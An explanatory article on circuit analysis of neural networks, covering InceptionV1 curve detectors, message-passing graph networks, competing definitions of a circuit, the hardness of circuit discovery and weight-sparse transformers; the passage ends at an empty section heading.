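# Circuit analysis of neural networks, from image models to graph neural networks

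## Background: image networks, graph networks and the circuits project

Circuit analysis is a method for explaining what a trained neural network computes. The analyst works out what individual units respond to, then examines the weights between them to see how some responses arise from others. Chris Olah and colleagues at OpenAI developed the method on InceptionV1, a network that classifies photographs, and published the results in 2020 and 2021. A graph neural network instead takes input such as a molecule or a set of papers that cite one another, but it also consists of units and weights, so the method might carry over. How far it does depends on details of how the two kinds of network compute.

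### Neurons and convolutions

A neuron takes numbers from the previous layer of the network, multiplies each by a weight, and adds up the products together with a constant called the bias. It outputs this total, or zero if the total is negative. This last step is called the ReLU (rectified linear unit), ReLU(x) = max(0, x). For example, suppose a neuron has weights 0.5, −1 and 1 and a bias of −1. Inputs of 2, 1 and 3 give 1 − 1 + 3 − 1 = 2, so the output is 2. Inputs of 2, 3 and 1 give −2, so the output is 0. An earlier neuron excites a later one through a positive weight and inhibits it through a negative weight. The finished weights need explaining because nobody picks them by hand. A training procedure adjusts them step by step until the network's outputs fit a large set of examples.

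In an image network, a neuron looks at a small patch and applies the same weights to every patch of the image. This is a convolution. *A Practical Tutorial on Graph Neural Networks* (2020) describes it as sliding a small matrix of learned weights, the filter, across the values of the previous layer. Here is a 3×3 filter:

$$\begin{pmatrix} -1 & 0 & 1 \\ -1 & 0 & 1 \\ -1 & 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

Lay it over a strip of image three pixels high and five wide, where 0 is dark and 1 is bright and every row reads 0, 0, 1, 1, 1. The filter fits in three places. In the first it covers 0, 0, 1 in each row, so each row contributes 1 and the total is 3. In the second it covers 0, 1, 1, and the total is again 3. In the third it covers 1, 1, 1, where the left and right columns cancel, and the total is 0. With no bias, the neuron's outputs are 3, 3 and 0: it responds where dark gives way to bright from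 left to right. Now reverse the strip, so that every row reads 1, 1, 1, 0, 0. The totals become 0, −3 and −3, and after the ReLU all three outputs are 0. (Strictly, this operation is cross-correlation, because a mathematician's convolution flips the filter first. Deep learning uses the name convolution anyway, as *Geometric Deep Learning* (2021) points out.)

A neuron in an image network, also called a channel, has one set of weights but many values, one for each position. A colour photograph enters with three channels (red, green and blue) and later layers have hundreds, so a filter needs a separate grid of weights for each input channel. *Visualizing Weights* (Voss, Cammarata and colleagues, 2021) describes the weights between two convolutional layers as a four-dimensional array indexed by horizontal offset, vertical offset, input channel and output channel. The weights between one earlier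 neuron and one later neuron form a small grid of numbers that one can print and look at.

### InceptionV1

*Going Deeper with Convolutions* (Szegedy, Liu and colleagues, 2014) introduced GoogLeNet, the network that the circuits researchers call InceptionV1. It was an entry in the 2014 ImageNet challenge, a contest in sorting photographs into 1,000 classes. The network takes a colour image of 224×224 pixels and passes it through 22 layers with trainable weights to produce the class scores.

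The network begins with three ordinary convolutional layers, labelled conv2d0, conv2d1 and conv2d2 in the circuits articles. Nine larger modules follow, from mixed3a to mixed5b. Each module runs filters of different sizes (1×1, 3×3 and 5×5) side by side, along with a branch that takes local maxima, and joins their outputs into one layer. The second module, mixed3b, has 480 neurons, each with a value at every point of a 28×28 grid. Large filters over many channels require a lot of computation, so a 1×1 convolution first reduces the number of channels. In the 5×5 branch of mixed3b, it reduces the 256 channels of mixed3a to 32, which the 5×5 filters then turn into 96. These bottlenecks make the weights harder to interpret, because they put a compressed layer between a neuron in mixed3a and a neuron in mixed3b.

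The grid gets coarser deeper in the network, from 28×28 to 14×14 to 7×7. The network then averages each of its 1,024 final channels over all positions and computes a weighted sum of these averages for each class.

The network has around 10,000 neurons, according to the introduction to the circuits articles in Distill, an online journal. Studying that many one at a time is a lot of work but feasible for a group of people, which was part of the reason for choosing this network.

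### Graph neural networks

A graph is a set of nodes with edges between some of them. In a molecule the atoms are nodes and the bonds are edges. Each node starts with a vector of numbers describing it, for instance which element the atom is, and the network revises these vectors layer by layer. Gilmer, Schoenholz and colleagues (2017), in *Neural Message Passing for Quantum Chemistry*, noticed that at least eight existing models followed one scheme, and wrote it down in general form:

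$$m_v = \sum_{u \in N(v)} M_t\left(h_u^{(t)}, h_v^{(t)}, e_{uv}\right)$$

$$h_v^{(t+1)} = U_t\left(h_v^{(t)}, m_v\right)$$

Here $h_v^{(t)}$ is the vector of node $v$ after $t$ rounds, $N(v)$ is the set of its neighbours and $e_{uv}$ describes the edge between $u$ and $v$. The function $M_t$ computes a message from each neighbour $u$, $m_v$ is the sum of these messages, and the function $U_t$ combines that sum with the node's own vector. Both functions are learned. If the task is to label each node, the final vectors are enough. If the task is to label the whole graph, a readout function pools all the node vectors into one answer, which must not depend on the order of the nodes. The sum can be replaced by any operation that ignores the order of the neighbours, such as the mean, the minimum or the maximum. *MINAR* (He, Jenne and colleagues, 2026) states the rule in this more general form.

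For example, the graph of nitromethane without its hydrogens has four nodes, with the nitrogen bonded to the carbon and both oxygens. Suppose each atom starts with a vector of three numbers that mark it as carbon, nitrogen or oxygen, and each message is the neighbour's vector. A neuron in the first layer could then compute ReLU(3 × own nitrogen entry + summed oxygen entry − 4).

| Node | Own vector (C, N, O) | Sum over neighbours (C, N, O) | Before ReLU | After ReLU |
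|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon | (1, 0, 0) | (0, 1, 0) | 0 + 0 − 4 = −4 | 0 |
| Nitrogen | (0, 1, 0) | (1, 0, 2) | 3 + 2 − 4 = 1 | 1 |
| First oxygen | (0, 0, 1) | (0, 1, 0) | 0 + 0 − 4 = −4 | 0 |
| Second oxygen | (0, 0, 1) | (0, 1, 0) | 0 + 0 − 4 = −4 | 0 |

The neuron is positive only at a nitrogen with at least two oxygen neighbours, the core of a nitro group. A nitrogen with a single oxygen gets 3 + 1 − 4 = 0, and a carbon with two oxygens gets −2, which the ReLU turns to 0. These weights are made up for illustration, and a trained network's weights may not be this simple.

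A second round spreads the information further. Suppose a neuron in the next layer adds up the first neuron's values over a node's neighbours. It gives 1 at the carbon and at both oxygens and 0 at the nitrogen, so the carbon's value now depends on oxygens two bonds away. In general, a node's vector after k rounds captures the structure within k steps of it (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2018, *How Powerful are Graph Neural Networks?*). To give an answer about the whole molecule, a readout can sum the first neuron's values over all nodes. The sum is 1 here and would be 2 for a molecule with two nitro groups.

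Three versions of the scheme come up again and again, and they differ mainly in how they aggregate:

- The graph convolutional network (GCN) of Kipf and Welling (2016), in *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks*, takes a kind of average over the node and its neighbours, scaled by how many neighbours each has, and multiplies it by one weight matrix per layer.
- The graph isomorphism network (GIN) of Xu and colleagues adds the neighbours' vectors to a multiple of the node's own and passes the total through a small neural network.
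- The graph attention network (GAT) of Veličković, Cucurull and colleagues (2017), in *Graph Attention Networks*, takes a weighted average, with weights that a learned function computes from the vectors of the two nodes on each edge.

The choice limits what a neuron can detect. Xu and colleagues showed that a sum can preserve the full collection of neighbours, while a mean keeps only the proportions and a maximum keeps only which kinds are present. With a maximum, the nitrogen above would receive (1, 0, 1) whether it had one oxygen neighbour or two, so the layer could not distinguish the two cases, whatever its weights. More elaborate designs exist, but none has replaced the plain sum in routine use, according to the survey *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains* (2026).

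Even networks that use the sum cannot distinguish some graphs. Xu and colleagues proved that no network of this family can separate two graphs that an older procedure, the Weisfeiler-Lehman test, fails to separate. For example, compare a ring of six nodes with two separate triangles, where every node has the same input. Every node in either graph has two neighbours identical to itself, and this stays true after every round, so all the nodes end up with the same vector. No neuron in such a network can therefore respond to the triangles but not to the ring.

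### What the two kinds of network share

An image network applies the same filter at every position, and a graph network applies the same message and update rule at every node. *Understanding Convolutions on Graphs* (2021) compares this to the weight sharing of convolutional networks. A neuron in a graph network therefore has a value at each node, just as one in an image network has a value at each position. This affects whether a circuit diagram should contain a single copy of each neuron or one copy for every node of the input graph, which is why He and colleagues draw attention to it.

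An image is a special kind of graph whose nodes are pixels. Every pixel away from the border has exactly eight neighbours, each in a known position, so a convolution can give the pixel above a different weight from the pixel at the bottom right, as *SelectionConv* (2022) explains. A node in a general graph may have one neighbour or a thousand, in no particular order, so the basic graph layer has to treat them all alike.

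The edge filter from earlier gives 3 for a 3×3 patch whose rows each read 0, 0, 1, and −3 for its mirror image, whose rows each read 1, 0, 0. Treating the central pixel as a node and summing its eight neighbours gives 3 for both patches, because each has three neighbours equal to 1 and five equal to 0. The sum therefore loses the direction of the edge.

GCN filters also have fewer weights than image filters. *Mesh-based graph convolutional neural networks for modeling materials with microstructure* (2021) compares a single 3×3 image filter, which has nine weights, with a single GCN filter, which has one weight and a bias. This matters for circuit analysis because a grid of weights with a visible shape connects two neurons in an image network, while only a single weight connects two neurons in a GCN. Any shape in a GCN has to come from the input graph or from several layers and neurons acting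 together.

Graph networks can recover some of the lost structure. The function $M_t$ can depend on the edge, so a chemical network can treat single and double bonds differently. *SelectionConv* sorts edges by spatial direction and gives each direction its own weights, which works for data that has such directions but not for a citation network, which has none.

### The circuits project

In 2018, Olah began trying to explain neurons through their weights. Others at OpenAI joined him, including Gabriel Goh, Nick Cammarata and Ludwig Schubert, and he presented the ideas in a 2019 keynote. Researchers often printed the weights of a vision network's first layer, which are easy to view because they connect directly to the colours of the image. But as far as Voss and colleagues knew, nobody before the project had mapped the weights between hidden layers to meaningful algorithms.

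Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) set out the programme in *Zoom In*, published in Distill on 10 March 2020. They made three claims, which they called speculative: that networks contain understandable features, that weights connect these features into understandable circuits, and that similar features and circuits form in different networks. Researchers in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside neural networks, disagreed about what to study and how to evaluate the results. Some wanted benchmarks and others wanted user studies. Olah and colleagues suggested judging such work by the standards of natural science instead, and studying a network empirically, much as biologists study an organism.

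In practice this means making claims that could turn out false. Someone who understands a circuit should be able to predict what will change when they edit its weights. Olah and colleagues acknowledged that a claim about a handful of neurons covers far less than a claim about the whole network's behaviour. They hoped that, with enough effort, researchers could break statements about behaviour down into statements about circuits, but their 2020 essay gave no example of this for a whole network.

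*Zoom In* opened a "thread", Distill's name for a series of short articles with invited criticism, organised through a public chat channel. Distill asked readers to treat the contents as early-stage, exploratory research. Most of the articles covered one family of neurons or one method, and the last, *Weight Banding*, was published on 8 April 2021. That December the AI company Anthropic started a successor series, the *Transformer Circuits Thread*, on transformers, the architecture behind large language models. The series describes its work as building heavily on the Distill articles. Much of the later search for circuits has also studied language models, often with whole blocks of a network as the units. He and colleagues returned to single neurons, the units used for InceptionV1, when they studied graph networks in 2026.

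## What counts as a circuit

The word "circuit" has two meanings. Olah and colleagues used it for a set of features in an image network together with the weights between them. Researchers who study language models mostly use it for a part of the network that reproduces one behaviour on its own. The two meanings require different evidence, so whether graph networks contain circuits depends partly on which meaning is used.

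### The three claims

*Zoom In* makes three claims, about features, circuits and their recurrence across networks. The first is that features are the fundamental unit of neural networks and correspond to directions, meaning weighted combinations of the neurons in one layer. Often a single neuron is enough. The third, which Olah and colleagues called universality, is that features and circuits recur across different tasks as well as different models.

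Olah and colleagues modelled these "deliberately speculative" claims on three that the biologist Theodor Schwann made about cells in 1839. Biologists still accept two of them, but the third, that cells form much as crystals do, was badly wrong. Olah and colleagues thought it useful to state a strong version of an idea even if part of it might be wrong.

The method depends much more on the claims about features and circuits than on universality. If features could not be understood, there would be little point in reading the weights between them. Polysemantic neurons, which respond to several unrelated things, are already a problem for the claim about features, and are one reason it refers to directions. The research could continue if universality failed, but Olah and colleagues wrote that researchers would then have to concentrate on a few important models instead of building a catalogue of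 features that applies to many. They called their evidence for universality anecdotal.

### Features and the weights between them

*Zoom In* defines a circuit in its glossary as a subgraph of a neural network. Its nodes are neurons or directions, and an edge joins each pair of nodes in adjacent layers. An edge between two neurons has the same weight as in the network. An edge between two directions $n_1$ and $n_2$ has the weight $n_1 W n_2^T$, where $W$ is the weight matrix between the two layers.

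For example, take two layers of two neurons each, with

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & -1 \\ 1 & 3 \end{pmatrix}$$

Each row holds the weights out of one earlier neuron and each column holds the weights into one later neuron. If $n_1 = (1, 0)$ and $n_2 = (0, 1)$, both directions are single neurons and the formula picks out the entry −1. Now let $n_1 = (1, 1)$, so that both earlier neurons count equally, and $n_2 = (1, -1)$, the first later neuron minus the second:

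$$n_1 W n_2^T = (3, 2)\begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ -1 \end{pmatrix} = 3 - 2 = 1$$

The earlier direction therefore excites the later one, but only weakly, because most of its effect cancels. The result also depends on the length of the directions (doubling $n_1$ doubles it), so comparing edges requires directions of equal length.

The formula leaves out the ReLU. Suppose only the first of the earlier neurons is active, with value 1, and the biases are zero. The later neurons then receive 2 and −1, which gives 2 − (−1) = 3 along $n_2$. The ReLU turns the −1 into 0, so the actual value along $n_2$ is 2. In a convolutional layer, an edge carries a grid of weights.

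Under this definition, a circuit does not have to explain an output of the network. It can sit entirely in the middle layers, and many of the circuits that Olah and colleagues studied had fewer than a dozen features. Any set of connected neurons technically qualifies, but a circuit is worth reporting when there is good evidence about what each feature responds to and the weights make sense given that evidence.

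### Subgraphs that reproduce a behaviour

A different definition of a circuit is convenient for language models. A transformer keeps a vector, called the residual stream, for each token (a word or part of a word). Attention heads move information between tokens, and blocks of ordinary neurons, called MLPs, process each token separately. Each component reads from the residual stream and adds its output back to it. A component in the first layer can therefore pass information directly to one in the tenth, and a definition that allows edges only between adjacent layers would exclude that connection.

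*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) describes how researchers usually find a circuit. They first choose a behaviour, a dataset that brings it out and a way to measure it. For example, the small language model GPT-2 Small completes the prompt "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with 18 or a higher number. They then decide how finely to divide the model, for instance into attention heads or single neurons. Finally, they remove as many connections as they can without losing the behaviour, and the subgraph that remains is the circuit.

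To test a subgraph $H$ of the full model $G$, Conmy and colleagues ran it on a prompt $x$ and gave every edge outside $H$ the value it takes on a corrupted prompt $x'$, one that does not call for the behaviour. (This replacement of internal values is known as patching.) They then measured how far the predictions had moved with the Kullback-Leibler divergence:

$$D_{KL}(G(x) \,\|\, H(x, x')) = \sum_i G_i \ln \frac{G_i}{H_i}$$

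Here $G_i$ and $H_i$ are the probabilities that the full model and the subgraph give to answer $i$. If the full model gives two answers 0.9 and 0.1 and the subgraph gives 0.8 and 0.2, the divergence is about 0.04. It is zero when the predictions agree. The ACDC algorithm works backwards from the output and deletes each edge whose removal raises the average divergence by less than a chosen threshold. On the task with the years, it kept 68 of the 32,000 edges in GPT-2 Small, and researchers had already found all 68 by hand.

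| | Olah and colleagues | Conmy and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Node | A neuron or a direction | Any component the researcher chooses, from a neuron to a whole block |
| Edge | The weight between nodes in adjacent layers | Any route by which one component's output enters another, including across several layers |
| Inputs covered | All inputs, since the weights do not change | The chosen dataset |
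| Evidence required | Tests of what each feature responds to, and weights that fit the results | Predictions close to the full model's when the rest of the network has corrupted values |

A circuit in Conmy's sense comes with a measurement of how much of the network's behaviour it accounts for. Conmy and colleagues treat working out what each component does as a separate, later step. A circuit in Olah's sense includes an interpretation from the start, but no such measurement.

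A circuit found using one dataset may not hold up when the inputs change slightly. *Certified Circuits* (2026) cites evidence that a search method called EAP-IG returns markedly different circuits when researchers paraphrase the prompts that define a behaviour. In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) tested whether circuits in small image classifiers stay close to the full network throughout a small neighbourhood of the test images. When the search checked only sampled images, 46.5% of circuits passed on CIFAR-10 (small photographs) and 19.2% on MNIST (handwritten digits). When it used software that proves a bound for the whole neighbourhood, all of them passed. On CIFAR-10 these circuits were only slightly larger, averaging 19 filters instead of 16, but each search took about 50 minutes instead of a fraction of a second.

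### Sufficiency, necessity and minimality

A circuit is sufficient if its output when run alone, $C(x)$, equals the whole network's output, $M(x)$, on the same input $x$. In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) distinguish local sufficiency, which covers a finite set of known inputs, from global sufficiency, which covers every possible input. The whole network is always sufficient, so sufficiency is only interesting when the circuit is small.

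A circuit is necessary for a behaviour if removing it from the network makes the behaviour fail. Adolfi and colleagues use a stricter definition, which requires the circuit to overlap with every sufficient circuit in the network.

Both properties depend on what "remove" means. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, selected 12 neurons in a small language model that was answering questions about capital cities. Setting them to zero cut the model's preference for the right answer by 27%. Replacing their values with those from other capital-city questions had almost no effect, because the values hardly vary between questions. The model's preference depended on the neurons being active, but there was no sign that they carried information about a specific capital, such as Paris.

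Minimality means that a circuit has no unnecessary components, and Hadad and colleagues distinguish four grades of it. Their example is a toy network with two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, each 0 or 1. Its six components are $v_1 = x_2$, $v_2 = v_3 = x_1$, $v_4 = v_5 = x_1 \oplus x_2$, and $v_6 = 0$, where ⊕ is exclusive or, which gives 1 when an odd number of its inputs are 1. The output combines all six components with ⊕. The duplicates cancel, so the output is always $x_2$.

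| Grade | Requirement for a sufficient circuit | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | Removing at least one particular component breaks it | $v_1, v_2, v_3, v_4, v_5$ |
| Locally minimal | Removing any single component breaks it | $v_1, v_2, v_3$ |
| Subset-minimal | Removing any group of components breaks it | $v_2, v_4$ |
| Cardinally minimal | No sufficient circuit has fewer components | $v_1$ |

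The second row is surprising because taking $v_2$ out of $\{v_1, v_2, v_3\}$ leaves $x_2 \oplus x_1$, which is wrong, but taking out both $v_2$ and $v_3$ leaves $x_2$, which is right. A search that tries one removal at a time would stop too early. This happens because adding a component can break a working circuit. For example, $v_1$ works alone but fails together with $v_2$. Hadad and colleagues proved that if additions never break a circuit, deleting components one at a time ends in a subset-minimal circuit.

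Criteria used for real language models have similar gaps. In *An evaluation of circuit evaluation metrics*, Niels and Iván examined the formal tests that Wang and colleagues had proposed for a circuit in GPT-2 Small. They showed that a circuit can pass the tests for faithfulness, completeness and minimality while containing a smaller circuit that also passes all three.

### Why a circuit need not be unique

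Suppose two units are duplicates, $u_1 = u_2 = 1$, and an output fires when their sum is at least 1.

| Units kept | Sum | Output fires? |
|---|---|---|
| $u_1$ and $u_2$ | 2 | Yes |
| $u_1$ only | 1 | Yes |
| $u_2$ only | 1 | Yes |
| Neither | 0 | No |

Either unit alone is sufficient, and neither is necessary, so there are two equally small circuits and the behaviour gives no reason to prefer one. If the threshold were 2, both units would be necessary and neither would be sufficient alone. Alternative circuits can also compute the same value in different ways. In the toy network of Hadad and colleagues, $\{v_1\}$ reads $x_2$ directly, while $\{v_2, v_4\}$ computes it as $x_1 \oplus (x_1 \oplus x_2)$.

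Méloux and colleagues studied this problem in 2025 as identifiability, the question of whether a behaviour has only one valid explanation. They used small networks trained on toy tasks, where they could list every candidate. According to Yavuz's summary, several circuits reproduced the same behaviour, and a single circuit also allowed several interpretations. To illustrate the second result, suppose a hidden unit outputs 1 only when both of its inputs are 1. One analyst could call it an AND unit, while another could treat 0 as the signal and call it a detector for "not both", so they would describe different algorithms for the same weights.

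Yavuz looked for alternatives in three pretrained language models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters. One question was who killed the father of the main character of *The Lion King*. The answer is Scar, and reaching it requires first identifying the main character as Simba. For each question, Yavuz chose 12 neurons and replaced their values with those from the simpler question about the intermediate step. This switched the model's preference to the intermediate answer in 28 of 32 cases, while replacing the values of 12 random neurons never did.

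Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of each group. The smallest subset that switched the answer had between one and eight neurons, and in 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neurons in common each switched it. Such pairs were more common when the model's initial preference was weak, though Yavuz chose the cutoff after looking at some of the data. These subsets are sufficient to change an answer, which is a weaker condition than being sufficient to produce it. For full circuits, Yavuz cites Chen and colleagues, who found structurally different circuits for the same task in large language models, each sparse and faithful to the model.

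If the alternative circuits do the same thing, the choice between them may be harmless, like the choice between $u_1$ and $u_2$. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) reports mixed evidence on whether they do. It cites a study by Bayat Makou and colleagues in which circuits with different structures carried out the same computation. Its own experiments varied seven defensible choices in the analysis, and the resulting circuits were not functionally interchangeable. A published circuit may therefore partly reflect the researchers' choices.

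### How hard it is to find a circuit

Yavuz could test every subset of 12 neurons because there are only 4,096. The 480 neurons of mixed3b in InceptionV1 have $2^{480}$ subsets, a number with 145 digits, so any practical method has to skip nearly all of them. Adolfi and colleagues asked whether such a method could still guarantee the right answer. They studied multilayer perceptrons, which are plain networks of layered neurons also used in transformers.

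Finding a sufficient circuit below a given size for one input is NP-complete. Checking a proposed circuit is quick because it only requires running the circuit, but no algorithm can find one in reasonable time in every case unless P = NP. Requiring the circuit to work on all inputs makes the problem harder still ($\Sigma_2^p$-complete), because even checking a proposed circuit is then difficult. Adolfi and colleagues also proved that the problem remains hard for shallow networks, and that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a circuit close to the smallest size.

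Quasi-minimal circuits are an exception, at least for a single input. If neurons are removed one at a time, in any order, some removal must break the behaviour, because the full network produces it and the empty one does not. Binary search finds such a removal in about nine tests for 480 neurons. The circuit just before that removal is sufficient and contains one neuron known to matter, but many of the others may be superfluous.

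Adolfi and colleagues think this explains the mixed record of methods like ACDC. These methods run too fast to solve the hard problems in general, but they are well suited to finding quasi-minimal circuits, which can look convincing on the test data and fail elsewhere. The hardness results are worst-case, and trained networks could have some structure that makes the search easier, but Adolfi and colleagues read the experiments so far as evidence against that. They see more promise in translating the single-input problem into logical satisfiability, for which good practical solvers exist.

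### Weight-sparse transformers

Another option is to train networks whose circuits are easier to find. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI did this in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025). After each training step, they set all but the largest weights in every matrix to zero, keeping fewer as training went on. In their sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. The models were trained on Python code, and most had eight layers and a residual stream of 2,048 channels. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) explains that the idea is to have many more neurons but give each only a few dozen connections.

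Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks that required the model to choose between two ways to continue a piece of code. For each task, they looked for the smallest set of nodes that still performed well when every other node was frozen at its average value. A node was a single neuron or channel, and an edge was a single nonzero weight. These circuits are therefore almost as fine-grained as Olah's, but the way they were tested is closer to Conmy's. At equal overall performance, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than those from ordinary dense models.

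The clearest example closes a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. It has 12 nodes and 9 edges:

1. In the first layer, one neuron responds to any opening quote. Another is positive for a double quote and negative for a single one.
2. In a later layer, an attention head uses the first neuron's signal to locate the opening quote, and copies the second neuron's signal from there to the end of the string.
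3. The sign of the copied signal determines which closing quote the model predicts.

The circuits were sufficient for their tasks by this test. They were also necessary, since performance collapsed when Gao and colleagues removed a circuit's few nodes and kept everything else.

A second circuit led to the kind of prediction that *Zoom In* had called for. The model closes a list with one bracket or two depending on a signal for open brackets, which it averages over all the preceding text. Gao and colleagues predicted that a very long list would dilute this average and make the model close a nested list with too few brackets. The complete model made this mistake, as did dense models of similar ability.

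Gao, posting on the forum LessWrong as leogao (2025), described the circuits as "global rather than datapoint dependent". One circuit does serve for all prompts of a task, but this is not global sufficiency as Adolfi and colleagues use the term. When Gao and colleagues checked the nodes on the full range of training text, only some kept a single meaning. Freezing the nodes outside the circuit at their averages is also a lenient test. In early experiments, the circuits had much more difficulty when those nodes took values from random text.

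The main obstacle is that a sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as a dense model of the same ability. Gao and colleagues had not managed to go beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits readable, and they do not expect to train leading models this way. As an alternative, they trained a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with learned maps that translate between the two. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quote and translated that change to the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quote. They had tried this on only two tasks, and the effect on the second was weaker.

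## Finding out what a neuron responds to

An analyst can find out what a neuron responds to by giving the network images and recording the neuron's values, much as neuroscientists record from cells in an animal's visual cortex. This doesn't require looking at any weights. The most thoroughly studied case is a family of ten neurons in mixed3b, the second module of InceptionV1. Each neuron responds to curves at a different angle, with a radius of around 60 pixels.

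Olah and colleagues gave seven arguments that these neurons detect curves. Three use the weights, and the other four use feature visualisation, dataset examples, synthetic images and joint tuning. No single test covers every way this claim could be wrong. A neuron might respond to something that tends to appear alongside curves, only to certain kinds of curve, or to both curves and something unrelated.

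### Feature visualisation

A feature visualisation is an image that a computer has adjusted until a chosen neuron responds strongly. If $h_p(x)$ is the neuron's value at position $p$ for the image $x$, and there are $P$ positions, the computer looks for

$$x^* = \arg\max_x \frac{1}{P}\sum_p h_p(x)$$

The search starts from random noise. At each step, the computer calculates how a small change to each pixel would affect the neuron's average value, then adjusts the pixels' brightness slightly to raise that average. The earlier edge filter has columns of −1, 0 and 1. On a single 3×3 patch, darkening the left column and brightening the right raises the filter's output before the ReLU, so the left column ends up black and the right column white. The middle column doesn't affect the output, so it keeps its original noise.

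In a deep network, this procedure mostly produces fine-grained noise that excites the neuron but looks like nothing in a photograph. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, did not fully understand why. They suspected layers that skip or pool positions, which create checkerboard patterns in the gradient. The search therefore needs regularisation, meaning some constraint that keeps the image closer to a natural one. They described three kinds:

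- Frequency penalties blur the image or penalise differences between neighbouring pixels. This removes noise, but it also weakens real edges.
- Transformation robustness means shifting, rotating or rescaling the image at random before each step, so that only patterns that survive these changes build up.
- Learned priors use a second model, trained on real images, to keep the result realistic. The pictures look best, but it may be unclear which parts come from the network under study and which from the second model.

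Most images in *Feature Visualization* used the second kind. Each image took 2,560 steps, and every step shifted the image by up to 16 and then 8 pixels, changed its scale by up to 5% and rotated it by up to 5 degrees. The computer also adjusted the image's spatial frequencies instead of its pixels, which reduced the noise further.

A single optimised image may show only one of several things that excite a neuron. To find others, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert optimised several images together and rewarded them for being different. For each image $a$, they computed a table $G_a$ that gives, for every pair of neurons in a layer, the sum over positions of the product of their values. Writing each table out as one long vector and scaling it to length 1 gives a vector $g_a$ for each image. They then added this term to the objective:

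$$C = -\sum_{a \neq b} g_a \cdot g_b$$

The product $g_a \cdot g_b$ is 1 when two tables match, so the term penalises images that excite the same combinations of neurons. For one neuron in mixed4a, the ordinary visualisation looked like the top of a dog's head, including the eyes. Some of the diverse images had no eyes, which suggested that the neuron responds mainly to the texture of fur. Photographs broadly confirmed this, and one that excited the neuron showed a spoon with a fur-like texture and colour. However, the diversity term can also add unrelated details to the images by pushing them to differ.

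Every visualisation of the curve detectors shows curves, even with the diversity term. The curves have contrasting colours on their two sides and short perpendicular lines along them, which the researchers call combing and cannot yet explain. The search changes pixels only to raise the response, so this is evidence that curves cause the neurons to fire and do not merely accompany the cause. It is also evidence against a second, equally strong trigger, since the same technique revealed a neuron that responds to both cats and cars. However, the images show only what produces the strongest responses, so the search could easily miss a weaker second trigger.

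### Dataset examples

Real images can show the rest of a neuron's activation range. Nick Cammarata and other members of the circuits project studied one curve detector, number 379 in mixed3b, on images from ImageNet. It fired in 11% of cases, and its average value before the ReLU was about −200. The frequency of activations fell exponentially as their strength increased.

| Value before the ReLU | Typical image |
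|---|---|
| Strongly positive | A curve like the one in the feature visualisation |
| Weakly positive | An imperfect curve, for example too flat or at a slightly wrong angle |
| Near zero | A straight line, no arc at all, or a curve about 45 degrees off |
| Strongly negative | A curve more than 45 degrees off |

The strongest examples included many clocks, so someone who looked only at these could conclude that the neuron detects clocks. The main weakness of dataset examples is that photographs mix the cause of a response with whatever usually appears next to it.

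To check the pattern more carefully, Cammarata sorted over 800 images by hand without seeing the neuron's activations. He used four groups: curves, imperfect curves, curves at an opposing angle and images with no curve. The sample had the same number of images from each activation range. His labels matched the activations well, and when the neuron fired strongly, the image almost always contained a suitable curve.

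But strong activations are so rare that most of the images he would call curves are among the far larger number that activate the neuron weakly or not at all. The researchers attributed part of this to labelling errors. They also argued that counting images is the wrong measure, because a strong activation affects later layers more than a weak one. If a neuron has the value 1 on 1,000 images and 500 on two others, each group contributes 1,000 to its total output. When images were weighted by activation, curves and imperfect curves accounted for 55% of the output of neuron 379.

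That figure is lower than one might expect from the name "curve detector". The researchers attributed the rest to labelling errors and to noisy images that wrongly activated the neuron. They visualised which earlier neurons had contributed to the response and found faint curves in many images that Cammarata had put in the "no curve" group. This explanation is plausible, but it relies on feature visualisation, so it is not fully independent of the first test.

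### Drawn curves and rotated photographs

Drawings avoid the clock problem because the experimenter decides exactly what they contain. The researchers drew curves with varying angles and radii, and found that simple drawings could excite the neurons up to 24 standard deviations above their average on the dataset. The drawings that excited the neurons most had about the same angle and curvature as the feature visualisation. Colour and fill made little difference.

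The neurons responded to a wide range of radii. They responded over a wider range of angles when the curve was tighter, as expected, since a tighter arc contains more directions. They also responded slightly to straight edges within a narrow range of angles. To test whether the neurons would respond to any shape pointing in the right direction, the researchers also drew corners and gradually rounded them off. The neurons responded somewhat to a corner when one of its sides lined up with the preferred curve, but they responded more as the corner became rounder.

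Barely visible changes in angle or curvature could shift a neuron's value by several standard deviations. "Curve detector" is therefore a good description of the neuron's overall behaviour but not a reliable guide to its exact value on a given image. Drawings also test only the alternatives someone thought to draw.

Joint tuning also uses photographs, but compares the responses of the whole family of curve detectors. The researchers took images that excited one detector and rotated them. As the images turned away from that detector's preferred angle in either direction, its response fell in a roughly bell-shaped pattern, while the next detector's response rose. The ten detectors are spread over 360 degrees, so they are 36 degrees apart on average. A detector is close to its firing threshold when a curve is about 45 degrees from its preferred angle, so neighbouring ranges overlap. The spacing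 is uneven, and other neurons that respond to curves at two different angles help fill the two larger gaps.

Rotation also showed that the simpler curve detectors in conv2d2 and mixed3a respond weakly to curves 180 degrees from their preferred angle, while those in mixed3b don't respond to such curves. Joint tuning is good evidence that the ten neurons detect the same thing at different angles, but it is a poor way to find unrelated triggers because it starts from images that already excite a neuron strongly.

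Olah and colleagues conceded that the seven arguments together do not rule out that these neurons might also fire for something else. They concluded only that any other triggers must be rare or produce weaker activations, and they thought the evidence met the standards of neuroscience.

### High-low frequency detectors and dog heads

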